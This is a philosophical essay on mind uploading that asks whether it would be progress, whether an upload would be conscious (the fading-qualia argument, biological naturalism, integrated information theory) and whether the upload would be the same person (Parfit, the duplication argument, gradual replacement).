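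An impersonal standard also gives no special reason to upload anybody. If a newly built artificial mind would be as happy or as knowledgeable as an upload, it counts for just as much, and it might be cheaper to make. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel rejects impersonal standards, writing that there is no cosmic viewpoint from which things have value, because value is always value to someone. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's idea that the universe has a purpose. It is a weaker argument for putting human lives first, since an upload or an AI system might also be someone to whom things have value.

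### Standards that start from human beings

The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives a secular reason for putting human lives first. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that the value of experiences can be relative to a species, so humans have a strong reason to remain human. This argument does not require humans to be superior to posthumans. A father has reason to care most about his own daughter without believing that she is the best child, and he can accept that other fathers have the same reason to care most about theirs. Similarly, humans may have reason to keep having the experiences that make a human life good, even if posthumans would have equally good reason to prefer their own.

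Agar's view helps with a problem that arises whenever a change alters the person who has to judge it. If someone no longer wants friends after her mind is changed, she will not miss them, and she may sincerely report that the change was an improvement. Almost any change could seem good when judged by the values it produces. On Agar's view, the values she has when deciding whether to change still count.

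Agar's argument is stronger against radical enhancement than against uploading itself. A faithful upload that thinks at human speed, lives among other people and remembers a human childhood might still have the experiences he wants to protect. It is unclear which species, if any, the upload would belong to, or why that should matter if the experiences are the same. Agar has other objections that don't rely on species, including the danger that posthumans would tyrannise everyone else and the risk that uploading would kill the person.

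Pope Leo XIV gives religious grounds for starting from human beings. On 15 May 2026 he signed a teaching letter on protecting the human person in the age of AI, which the Holy See Press Office announced in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us* says the letter contrasts two views of the human being. On the first, God created people in his image, so they have a dignity that they did not earn and cannot lose. On the second, which the essay attributes to transhumanist thinking, people are raw material for improvement. The pope warns that people may come to regard themselves as "a project to be optimized" and forget that they are meant for relationships with others.

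When the pope presented the letter, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sat beside him. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this show of unity as misleading. The pope warns against seeking transcendence by earthly means instead of through faith. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that AI will speed up medicine until most people alive today can live as long as they want, though he adds that biology may not allow it.

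A reader can accept part of the pope's case without sharing his religion. If intelligence gives people their worth, then a sufficiently intelligent machine is worth more than any of them, and a clever adult is already worth more than a baby. Most people reject the conclusion about the baby, which is a reason to doubt the assumption behind both. But unearned dignity doesn't by itself rule out uploading, because if the upload were the same person, she would keep that dignity. A Catholic who objects to uploading in particular needs a further claim. Aleteia's *Why the ideology of AI looks so much like religion* (2026) draws one such claim from Aristotle and Aquinas, that a human self is embedded in a body and made for relationships.

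The same Aleteia article compares the uploaded mind to the resurrection and treats the hope for it as a religious longing without the religion. The New York Review of Books essay finds similar parallels with religion in Kurzweil, but its reviewer concedes that they do not invalidate his arguments.

Shannon Vallor, a humanist and philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks many humanists defend the wrong thing. In an interview for Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she describes the current contempt for humanity as a symptom of loneliness and broken trust that people mistake for enlightenment. But she also calls it naive to imagine a "blueprint" of the human from which technology takes us away, because our ancestors changed themselves with language, tools and buildings. She calls this "autofabrication", or self-making, a term from the Spanish philosopher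 José Ortega y Gasset. As far as anyone knows, she says, only humans have to decide each day whether to live as they did the day before.

If Vallor is right, changing human nature is not enough reason to condemn uploading. But it doesn't help advocates to point out that people have always changed themselves, because they have often done it badly. Vallor says she has no principled reason to think machine minds impossible, but she objects to how improvement is measured. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she argues that a machine does not become superhuman by outperforming people at many tasks, any more than a cheetah does by running faster. The same objection applies to Kurzweil, who measures the progress of minds in calculations per second.

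### What uploads might lose

Critics often say that uploading would take away the body. Rubin points out that a person's wishes, duties and understanding of the world at forty-five differ from those she had at sixteen, partly because her body has aged. Transhumanists reply that an upload could have a simulated or robotic body, and More would let people choose. A simulated body could even grow old. But a person who can cancel her old age whenever it becomes unpleasant differs from someone who has to live with it, and it is hard to say whether she has lost something important or only avoided the unpleasantness.

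Mortality is a less convincing example, because uploads would not be immortal. Rubin thinks that love and courage are inseparable from being finite, and Agar fears that a very long life would lose some of its most valuable experiences. But Rubin himself reports that Kurzweil expects about half the machine world's computing power to go on security against viruses and other attacks. According to the New York Review of Books essay, disks also fail, and war or economic collapse could bring down the civilisation that maintains them. If the critics are right about these dangers, uploads would still often need courage.

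The threat to human ties is more serious. The reviewer argues that love and friendship require people who are separate from one another. He mentions George Eliot's story *The Lifted Veil*, in which a man's ability to read other people's thoughts ruins his marriage. This is a strong objection to the merged minds that Moravec and Kurzweil predict, though an upload who kept her thoughts to herself could avoid it. She would still have trouble with people who had not uploaded. If she thought a thousand times faster than her daughter, a ten-minute conversation would seem to her to last about a week. She could slow down to talk, but she would then give up the speed that was supposed to be one of the main benefits of uploading, and her faster colleagues would continue working without her.

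### The reversal test

Transhumanists suspect that many of these objections come from a preference for whatever people are used to. To check for this, Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed asking people who say it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. If they say that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present amount is about the best available. That could be true, but it would be a surprising coincidence, so they should explain why they believe it.

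LessWrong's entry *reversal test* applies the test to length of life. Suppose a critic in a country where people typically live to eighty says that living to 160 would make life less meaningful, because people would put things off and grow bored. The test is to ask whether it would be better to die at forty. If a deadline gives life meaning, an earlier deadline should give it more. Almost nobody accepts that, so the critic has to explain why eighty is about right. It isn't enough to say that people are used to it, since people in a country where most died at fifty could have defended fifty the same way.

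The critic may still answer that families, careers and pensions have grown up around lives of a certain length, and that doubling it quickly might leave the same people in charge for a century. That is a reason to be careful about the change, and perhaps to make it slowly, but not a reason to think that eighty is the ideal length. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the challenge, so the test only moves the burden of proof. It doesn't show that a longer life is always better. The best length might be 300 years, and someone who reached that age could run the test again and have a good answer.

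Bostrom and Ord apply the test to a hypothetical treatment for improving human cognition and conclude that the case for it, judged by its consequences, is very strong. The test is harder to apply to uploading because it needs a quantity that could go up or down, such as years of life or memory capacity. People cannot be less uploaded than they are now, so there is nothing to reverse. The test can therefore support some of the benefits in premise 3, but someone can consistently want all of those benefits and still refuse to get them by uploading.

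### Progress without evolution

The defensible claim is more modest than Moravec's or Kurzweil's. Uploading would be progress for a person if it gave her more of what she has good reason to value than she would otherwise have, without imposing a greater loss on other people. This claim doesn't depend on any trend or cosmic purpose, and whether it is true can vary from person to person. A dying woman who wants to finish her work and see her grandchildren grow up would be comparing life as an upload with death, while a healthy man of thirty would be giving up a body he likes and perhaps decades of ordinary family life.

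The claim that uploading would be progress for humanity needs much more support. Its advocates would have to show that the benefits reached more than a few people and that those who refused could still live well, and a history of brains and computers can't establish either. People who hold an impersonal standard could skip some of this and count only the happiness or knowledge that results, but then they would have no reason to prefer uploads to other minds that did equally well. If lives are what matter, both versions of the claim also depend on uploads being conscious, since a program that felt nothing could not have a better life than anyone.

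## Whether an uploaded mind would be conscious

A conscious being has subjective experiences, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a toothache. Even if an emulation copied everything a person says and does, that would not settle whether it has any experiences.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the worst case as "a Disneyland with no children". It would be a society with technology far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but nobody in it would be conscious, so its economic miracles would benefit no one.

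If uploads behaved exactly like the people they replaced but felt nothing, a series of choices that each looked sensible could leave no one conscious to benefit from uploading. The first volunteers would still tell their families that they felt wonderful. The families might follow them, the economy would grow, and surveys would record high levels of happiness. Wrongly assuming that uploads are conscious would therefore be worse than most mistakes about uploading, which would only reduce its benefits.

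### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists expect an accurate upload to be conscious because they think mental states are determined by what they do. The best-known argument for this conclusion relies on a slightly weaker assumption, the principle of organizational invariance, which Chalmers (1995) defends in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Under this principle, any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has the same kind of experiences. An emulation copies this organization, which consists of the system's parts, their possible states and the rules by which those states change. Chalmers presents the principle as a law of nature, not a truth of logic. He accepts that the idea of an unconscious duplicate of a brain is not contradictory, but argues that no such duplicate could exist in the actual world.

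To show this, Chalmers assumes the opposite, that a robot could have silicon chips organised exactly like the neurons in a woman's brain but feel nothing. Surgeons could turn her brain into the robot's by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. Moravec's surgeon works in layers, but the idea is the same. In Chalmers's example, the woman is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms and hearing the crowd roar. She experiences all of this vividly at first, but no experience is left once every neuron has been replaced.

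Her experience might vanish all at once when one particular neuron is replaced. Surgeons could then switch all of her visual experience on and off by swapping that neuron for a chip and back again. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

The other possibility is that her experience fades. Halfway through, she sees pale pink where she used to see bright red, and hears a distant rumble instead of a roar. But her brain is organised as before, so she still talks about the bright uniforms and complains about a headache she can barely feel. She is wrong about nearly everything she is experiencing, even though she is attentive and rational. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that her experience does not fade at all, in which case the robot is conscious too. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience "qualia", so this is known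 as the fading-qualia argument.

The fading-qualia argument leaves open whether the robot's experiences would be like the woman's, since it might see blue where she sees red. The dancing-qualia argument is meant to rule this out. Chalmers divides the replacement into ten equal steps and argues that at least one must make a noticeable difference, since ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue. In his thought experiment, surgeons install chips for that tenth of the brain next to the living tissue, with a switch between the two. When someone flips the switch, the apple on the woman's desk looks blue to her instead of red, and when they flip it back, it looks red again. Her functional organization is the same in both positions, so she never remarks on the change, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than the fading case, though he later came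 to think the fading argument was stronger.

### Which premise the critics reject

The philosopher John Searle rejected the assumption that the woman's beliefs would stay the same. In his version, a patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons fire just as they would have without the operation and the chips only do the work of the neurons they replaced. A terrified mind that changed no process in the brain would have to exist independently of it.

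In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) argues that the woman need not notice the apple changing colour. If the replaced circuit sends exactly the same signals to the front of the brain, her introspection may not detect the change in her experience. This is a serious problem for the dancing-qualia argument, because Chalmers designed the case so that those signals would stay the same.

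Ned Block, another philosopher, denies that the half-replaced patient's mind is working properly. Chalmers infers that it is because her functional organization is unchanged, but Block objects that this assumes only functional organization matters, which is the point in dispute. If experience depends on living neurons, her introspection is failing badly. People with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see, show that people can be this wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that people with the syndrome have impaired reasoning, whereas the patient still reasons normally.

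*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) includes Block's objection and also questions whether experience has to either fade or suddenly vanish. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replaced it with gold, one tiny piece at a time, it would at some stage be unclear whether the statue still counted as bronze, but it would never become a bronze of somebody else. If consciousness is a pattern of activity in a brain, the half-replaced woman may be in a similar position. It would be indeterminate whether she has her original vivid experience, but she would definitely not have a paler one, so she would not be conscious of pale pink while believing it to be bright red.

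Some philosophers think every vague word has a sharp boundary that people cannot locate. Mogensen offers them the analogy of a sentence about bright yellow socks, copied out in ever fainter pencil. The writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until the sentence is illegible. Experience might likewise stay vivid until the brain activity is no longer enough to carry it.

Mogensen's reply depends on consciousness belonging to the pattern as a whole. Otherwise, surgeons could replace the visual areas first and produce a patient who heard normally, saw nothing and failed to notice, the kind of case Chalmers finds incredible. Mogensen admits his assumptions are controversial, but they are not strange, and anyone who already holds a biological theory of consciousness could accept them.

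Other critics doubt that the chips could do everything neurons do. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, reports examples from the philosopher Rosa Cao and others. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain by diffusing through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would need to detect it at an enormous number of points. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, which a chip would not need to do. Chalmers can reply that his principle only covers systems with the same organization, so it would still be true if silicon could never have that organization. But the principle is no use to someone who wants to upload if nobody can build such a system. A model of a whole brain might avoid some of these problems, because it could calculate the concentration of the gas instead of detecting it. The model would need more data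 and a faster computer, but this alone is no reason to think it would feel nothing.

### From a silicon brain to a program

Even if every step of the fading-qualia argument works, it shows only that a brain-shaped network of chips, one for each neuron, would be conscious. Most uploading proposals instead involve a program on an ordinary computer, where a limited number of processors update billions of stored values.

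Chalmers extends the argument to cover this case. He replaces the neurons with tiny people who pass messages to one another, then has them combine their tasks and keep written records of each part's state, until a single person does all the work. He argues that the experience survives as long as the causal organization does, although it does not belong to the person keeping the records. Someone might accept that a silicon brain would be conscious and still reject this conclusion.

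According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, a conventional computer running a perfect emulation of a brain would have almost no consciousness, even if the upload sincerely said otherwise. The theory holds that a physical system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a unified whole, beyond what they would do as separate pieces. Its measure of this, Φ (phi), is zero for a system that could be cut in two without changing how its parts act on one another. Under the theory, the relevant parts of a computer are its physical circuits, not the neurons that its program describes. In a conventional processor, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the machine breaks up into many small, weakly integrated groups. A machine with physical circuits connected like the neurons in a brain might have a great deal of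 consciousness, even if it were made of silicon. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) notes that critics have found an approach based on causal structure hard to test.

Searle's general objection to conscious programs, made in 1980, was that simulating a process is different from having it. A computer that simulates a storm, for example, stays dry. He also considered a program that copied the brain of a Chinese speaker. A man who knows no Chinese could carry it out by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one valve for each synapse. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Chalmers replies that a mass of neurons does produce consciousness, even though that seems just as odd.

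Searle's storm analogy doesn't settle the matter either. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, because adding just means getting from certain inputs to certain outputs by suitable steps. As Seth puts it, a simulation is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is enough to produce it. Searle's analogy therefore works only if consciousness is like rain rather than arithmetic. His opponents can agree that a simulated storm isn't a real one and still expect an upload to be conscious.

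### Consciousness and living matter

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues that simulating a brain probably would not produce consciousness, just as simulating rain does not make anything wet. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Part of his case is that brains have no clear division between software and hardware. Engineers design this division into computers, and maintaining it takes constant error correction, which uses energy. Brains run on very little energy and evolved without any such design, so what they compute is probably tied to the tissue that computes it. If so, the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom's plan depends on might not exist.

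Seth also tries to explain what being alive contributes to consciousness. In his account, perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, and some of its most basic guesses concern the body. The brain both detects the body's condition and controls it, for example by raising blood pressure as a person stands up. He thinks emotions and moods, which feel good or bad, come from this regulation. Even single cells work to stay alive by constantly rebuilding themselves, which computers don't do. An upload could have a simulated heart and appetite, but no living body would depend on them.

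Seth allows that life need not be based on carbon, and he does not claim to have proved conscious machines impossible. His critics mostly question his inference from what brains are like to what consciousness requires. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a reply to one of his talks, concludes that he identifies features that could be essential to consciousness but gives no strong evidence that they are. A bird's flight depends on its metabolism at every moment, but aeroplanes fly without one, and consciousness might likewise depend on metabolism only in living things. Seth could answer that flying is something a thing does, while consciousness may not be, but that returns the argument to whether functionalism is true.

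Some researchers hold positions in between. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks brains compute with a mixture of continuous and discrete signals that digital computers don't use. He argued in 2021 that even a realistic simulation of a brain would probably not have a conscious mind like the original's. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) discusses a related view, based on the fact that a digital computation proceeds in discrete steps and can be paused without affecting the result. It comments that the connection between such features and consciousness remains "somewhat implicit". Piccinini's conclusion has the same weakness, because showing that a computer approximates a brain's signals imperfectly would not show that the imperfection removes experience.

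*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) sets out what each side would have to prove. If consciousness depends on biochemistry, a digital upload would not be conscious, for the same reason that a simulated chloroplast, the part of a plant cell that captures sunlight, makes no sugar. If it depends on a form of organization that other materials can share, an upload could not be ruled out for running on a digital computer instead of living tissue, but running on a computer would not be enough to make it conscious. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and to unexpected abilities in very simple systems. These examples make it doubtful that anyone can convincingly limit which materials could support consciousness, but they don't show that silicon could.

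### What the copy must include

Even a functionalist has to decide which functions to copy. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, would be enough. It leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit. Many antidepressants act on these chemicals rather than the wiring, and a drug can make someone calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering any connections.

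Sandberg and Bostrom already wanted to capture the chemistry of each connection, so this objection is stronger against popular accounts of uploading than against their roadmap. But Mandelbaum also sees a dilemma for anyone who accepts that such details matter to the mind. They can adopt a biological theory, on which the upload would feel nothing, or say that the important functions lie below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. On the second view, uploads could still be conscious, but a faithful one would require much more data, and he thinks a molecule-for-molecule copy would be entirely unfeasible for a long time.

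Mandelbaum also asks whether an upload without feelings would do anything. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and a mind that wanted nothing might not think. Uploads might turn out to be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate. Bostrom's society without consciousness would then stop functioning, which would at least serve as a warning. But this could happen only if the copy left out something that affects behaviour. If the model reproduces the brain activity that makes a hungry woman go to the fridge, the upload will go to her simulated fridge whether or not she feels hungry.

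### Why asking the upload doesn't help

An accurate emulation of a person who says she is conscious will say that it is conscious. Functionalists and biological naturalists can both predict this before anyone switches it on. Write *C* for "the upload is conscious" and *R* for "it reports being conscious". Bayes's rule gives the odds after hearing the report:

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)]

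If the copy is accurate, the upload will almost certainly report being conscious whether or not it is, so the likelihood ratio is effectively 1 and the odds that it is conscious don't change. A sceptic who began with odds of one to nine should still hold them after a year of moving conversations with the upload. If an upload said that everything had gone dark, that would mostly be evidence that the copying had failed.

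People have better evidence of one another's consciousness than they would have of an upload's, because they share both behaviour and biology. An upload would share the behaviour and, if the copy is good, the internal organization that produces it, but not the living tissue. Its claim to be conscious therefore deserves more weight than the same words from a chatbot, which learned them from human writing. How much more depends on whether internal organization is what matters for consciousness, which the upload's testimony can't settle.

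Experiments on people can still test particular theories. The psychologist George Sperling, for example, briefly showed people twelve letters in three rows of four. When asked for all the letters, they could name three or four. But when a signal told them which row to report after the letters had disappeared, they could name three or four from whichever row it indicated. Block, as Mandelbaum explains, takes this result to show that people consciously see all twelve letters but can get only a few into thought and speech. That would be a problem for global workspace theory, which holds that a state is conscious when it is available to many other mental processes, such as reasoning and speech. Other researchers dispute that people consciously see every letter. Even if Block is right, an emulation would copy the activity in the visual areas along with everything else, so the experiment would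 refute one functionalist theory without showing that uploads are unconscious.

Researchers can also test brains for scale separation. Seth describes measures of whether knowing a system's finer details improves predictions of its larger-scale behaviour. If knowing about the molecules inside neurons doesn't improve predictions made from the neurons' activity, a model at the level of neurons has probably captured how the brain works. Engineers could use such a test to decide what to put in the model, but not to find out whether the finished model feels anything.

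No single test for consciousness is decisive, so in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) combine evidence about a system with degrees of belief in rival theories. They group the theories by what consciousness is supposed to depend on: behaviour, computation, the system's physical causal structure, its organization as a living organism, or its interaction with an environment. When they tried the method on current chatbots, the estimated probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the method is and does not measure the real probability.

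The same approach can be applied to an upload. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that consciousness depends on computation, a 20 per cent chance that it depends on physical causal structure and a 30 per cent chance that it depends on being alive, and is sure that the upload is an accurate copy. An upload on an ordinary computer would then have about a 50 per cent chance of being conscious, and one on hardware connected like a brain would have about a 70 per cent chance. The figures are invented, but they show that the choice of computer could matter as much as the quality of the scan.

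Most experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) favoured the view that computers could have experiences in principle, though some suggested that experience might require a biological substrate or that a future theory might rule digital minds out. Someone who accepts the majority view could still be far from confident that a particular upload would be conscious.

### Choosing while the question is open

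Someone considering a destructive scan has to act on odds like these. A healthy man might expect to live another fifty years, or a thousand as an upload. If only years of conscious life count, and the upload would be him, he should accept any chance of consciousness above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of a thousand is fifty. Few people would trade fifty fairly secure years for a 10 per cent chance of a thousand, and refusing needn't be irrational. The expected-value calculation ignores how bad the likely outcome is, which here is that he dies at once and leaves behind a machine that behaves like him but isn't conscious.

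Someone about to die would risk far less by being scanned, so for most people, doubt about whether the upload would be conscious is a reason to postpone the scan until they are close to death, or until just after it if technicians could still preserve the brain well enough.

Cautious people who let others upload first could learn about crude failures, such as lost memories or seizures, but not whether uploads are conscious, because the early uploads would sound equally enthusiastic whether or not they felt anything. Waiting would help answer that question only if the science of consciousness improved in the meantime. Large numbers of apparently happy uploads could even make the problem worse by persuading people that there was nothing left to investigate.

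The uncertainty should also affect how people treat any uploads that already exist. Chandaria and colleagues warn that denying consciousness to digital minds that have it could leave them suffering on an enormous scale with no legal protection. They also warn that people who wrongly attribute consciousness to machines might give them resources and rights at the expense of humans and animals. If there is a 50 per cent chance that uploads can feel anything, people have strong reason not to torture them and also not to replace everyone with them. A society could protect its uploads while making sure that many people kept their biological brains.

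## Whether the upload would be the same person

Even if an upload is conscious, the person who entered the scanner may be dead. The upload could be a new person who starts life with somebody else's memories.

Take a forty-year-old woman called Ruth, who goes to a clinic for a scan. Her visit could end in any of these ways:

- The scan destroys her brain, and the clinic runs one upload.
- The scan destroys her brain, and the clinic runs two uploads, one in Lisbon and one in Toronto.
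- The scan does no damage. The clinic runs one upload, and Ruth puts on her coat and goes home.

Every upload remembers Ruth's childhood, loves her daughter and plans to collect her from school. Each will say she is Ruth and that the scan worked. The woman in the coat will also say she is Ruth, so asking the uploads helps as little here as it did with consciousness.

Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two cars from one production line may be alike in every detail, but only one of them is the car you bought. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, illustrates the distinction by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Chalmers bases his case for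 conscious uploads on their having the right organization. The twin has that organization too but is a different person, so the case can't show that an upload would be the same person as the original.

### What survival requires

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone numerically the same person over time, and their accounts give different verdicts on Ruth.

| Account | What it takes for Ruth to continue | One upload | Two uploads | One upload, and Ruth goes home |
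|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Overlapping chains of memory, character and intention | She survives as the upload | She is neither, on the usual version | Disputed, because both continue her mind |
| Same living body or brain | The organism, or at least its brain, stays alive | She dies | She dies | She survives as the woman who goes home |
| Closest continuer | Some later being continues her closely enough, and more closely than any rival | She survives as the upload | She is neither, because they tie | She survives as the woman who goes home |
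| Parfit | Identity matters less than psychological links | What matters continues | What matters continues twice | What matters continues twice |

Psychological continuity doesn't require Ruth to remember everything. At forty she may have forgotten being four, but she remembers being ten, and at ten she remembered being four. However, two uploads would continue her mind equally well. If both were Ruth, they would also be each other, so one could not die while the other lived on, as the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics points out of such copies. Defenders of the account therefore usually add that continuity counts only if it doesn't branch. But Ruth's mind also branches when she goes home while an upload runs on a computer upstairs, so under this rule the upload would end her existence as she was leaving. Defenders could avoid this by requiring continuity to have its normal cause,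 a living brain, but then even a single upload would not be Ruth.

Supporters of the bodily accounts disagree about brain transplants. Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, describes a dying crash victim who can have either a scan, with the upload controlling a new body, or a dangerous operation to move the living brain into a new body. If a person is a brain, the operation could save the patient but the scan could not. If a person is a whole organism, the patient stays behind with the injured body, and neither procedure helps.

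The philosopher Robert Nozick's closest-continuer account avoids some of these problems, but it makes Ruth's survival depend on events that don't affect her. When the clinic runs the Lisbon upload, the upload will be Ruth if nobody starts another copy in Toronto at the same moment, and somebody else if they do, even though nothing in Lisbon differs. Chalmers notes that some people find this kind of dependence unacceptable.

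Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people worry too much about identity. If surgeons moved half of a woman's brain into a new body and destroyed the other half, she would survive, provided that half a brain was enough to carry on her mental life. If they instead moved each half into its own body and both operations worked, she couldn't be both of the resulting people, and there would be no reason to say she was one and not the other. So she would be neither. But either operation alone would have saved her, so it would be odd to call the success of both as bad as death. Parfit concluded that people have reason to care about psychological connection rather than identity, and this connection can hold between one person and more than one later person.

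On Parfit's view, two uploads would be about as good for Ruth as ordinary survival. Courts could settle who gets the house and who is married to her husband without deciding that she had died. The case where Ruth goes home and learns that she has a week to live is harder. Parfit considered a similar case, in which a teleporter builds a replica on Mars but leaves the original on Earth with a failing heart. He thought the original's prospects were about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in Ruth's position would be terrified, and hearing that the upload was well would comfort them only as news of a healthy sister might. Their fear is a reason not to rely on Parfit's view when deciding whether to be scanned, though it doesn't refute the view, which he knew was hard to believe.

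### The argument from duplication

The best-known argument against survival compares a scan that leaves Ruth alive with one that doesn't. Adapted to her, Chalmers's version goes:

1. If the scan leaves Ruth alive, the upload is not Ruth.
2. If the upload is not Ruth when the scan leaves her alive, it is not Ruth when the scan destroys her brain.
3. So if the scan destroys her brain, the upload is not Ruth.

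Premise 1 is natural because the woman who goes home keeps Ruth's house, job and marriage, and almost everyone would treat the upload as a copy. Premise 2 is plausible because the clinic makes the upload from the same data in both cases, and killing the original doesn't seem to turn a copy into Ruth.

Pigliucci's *Mind uploading* (2014), a reply to Chalmers in the same book, relies on the same comparison. If the only difference is that one procedure destroys the original, he asks, how can anyone avoid calling that procedure suicide or murder? In a response published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher objects that Chalmers had already given this argument and that Pigliucci ignores gradual replacement. Both points are fair, but neither addresses the argument as it applies to destructive scans.

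Changing only the timing strengthens the case for premise 2. Suppose the clinic lets Ruth go home and kills her a week later, leaving only the upload. That is plainly murder. It would still be murder if the clinic waited an hour, or a second, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't be murder if the clinic didn't wait at all.

Closest-continuer theorists reject premise 2, but they must then accept that survival depends on whether a rival exists. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to treat the scan as a division, as Parfit would. Ruth then continues in both the woman and the upload, even if she is strictly identical to neither or only to the woman. This reply also deals with the timing. If the clinic waits a week, it kills a woman who wants to live and destroys a week of experience that the upload doesn't share. With a shorter delay, the woman has less that the upload lacks, and with no delay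 she has nothing that it lacks. But the reply works only for someone who agrees with Parfit that psychological connection is enough. Someone who thinks Ruth can't survive without her brain will say that she loses everything whether or not the clinic waits.

The argument in Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) applies even if the original person does not survive the upload. Torres argues that copying a program can give two copies of the same mind, but that a self cannot be duplicated. If there were two copies of you and one died, you would be alive and dead at once. If one was in France and the other in China, you would be in two places at once. Torres concludes that uploading a mind is not uploading a self, and quotes Pigliucci's description of uploading as "a very technologically sophisticated (and likely very, very expensive) form of suicide".

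This shows that Ruth can't be both the Lisbon upload and the Toronto upload, but not that she would fail to survive as a single upload that nobody copied. Practical Ethics mentions that about 1 in 200 early embryos split into identical twins, neither of which is numerically identical to the original embryo. The other 199 could presumably have split too, but nobody infers that each of them stopped existing and was replaced by a new embryo. If the mere possibility of duplication ruled out survival, nobody would survive until tomorrow if there were a machine that could copy living people molecule by molecule, even if it stayed switched off.

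Another response is to accept that a person can be in two places at once. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could preserve a person only if minds were abstract objects, like novels. *Middlemarch* can be in both France and China, and it survives if any one copy burns. Goldwater says that the leading theories of personal identity instead treat the mind as a particular thing, and that Chalmers's defence of uploading fails because he does the same. But two uploads of one person would not share experiences as copies of a novel share a text. If one has a toothache, the other doesn't feel it, so it is hard to believe that they are the same person.

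In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) distinguishes between a person as a token and as a type. The particular Ruth who entered the clinic is a token, like one printed copy of a book, while the kind of person she is, with her memories and character, is a type. Walker accepts that uploading loses the token but argues that it preserves the type, and that the token may have good reason to think this is worth its own loss. He also argues that uploading raises no harder questions about identity than moving a person into another biological body would, so anyone who thinks a person would survive that move should have a reason for treating a computer differently.

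### Whether gradual replacement is safer

Gradual replacement appears to avoid the duplication argument, because there is never a second person. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a brain over 100 months, 1 per cent each month, with silicon circuits that do the same work. Losing 1 per cent of her brain in this way shouldn't turn Ruth into somebody else, so she is still Ruth after the first month. By the same reasoning, the person after each later month is the same person as the month before. If *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*, so the person with a wholly silicon brain is Ruth.

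A critic who rejects this conclusion has to say either that one step kills Ruth or that she dies by degrees. If one step is fatal, surgeons could divide it into smaller steps until a single neuron made the difference between life and death, in which case the ordinary loss of neurons might be killing people all the time. If she dies by degrees, Chalmers asks whether the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain is also slowly killing everyone. Critics who think Ruth is a living brain can answer that her cells build new molecules into living tissue, so the same living brain continues, whereas the surgeons leave less of it alive every month.

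*Downloading Hauskeller*, a Conscious Entities blog post on the philosopher Michael Hauskeller's work, suggests that the old person might gradually disappear while a new one keeps up the same outward behavior. It compares this to covering a picture of a man, one line of pixels at a time, with a picture of his identical twin. Nobody can see the change, but the result is a picture of the twin. However, the new pixels come from a photograph of someone else, whereas the surgeons model every replacement circuit on Ruth's own. The analogy works only if her replacement parts already belong to another person, which is what it is meant to prove.

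The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that an ordinary object follows an unbroken path through space, but only information about Ruth, and no part of her, travels from the scanner to the computer. Schneider is pessimistic about gradual replacement for the same reason. Her pessimism seems right when each neuron's work passes by radio to a computer outside the skull. It seems less clearly right when surgeons put circuits exactly where the neurons were, because something in Ruth's head then keeps working without interruption throughout the 100 months.

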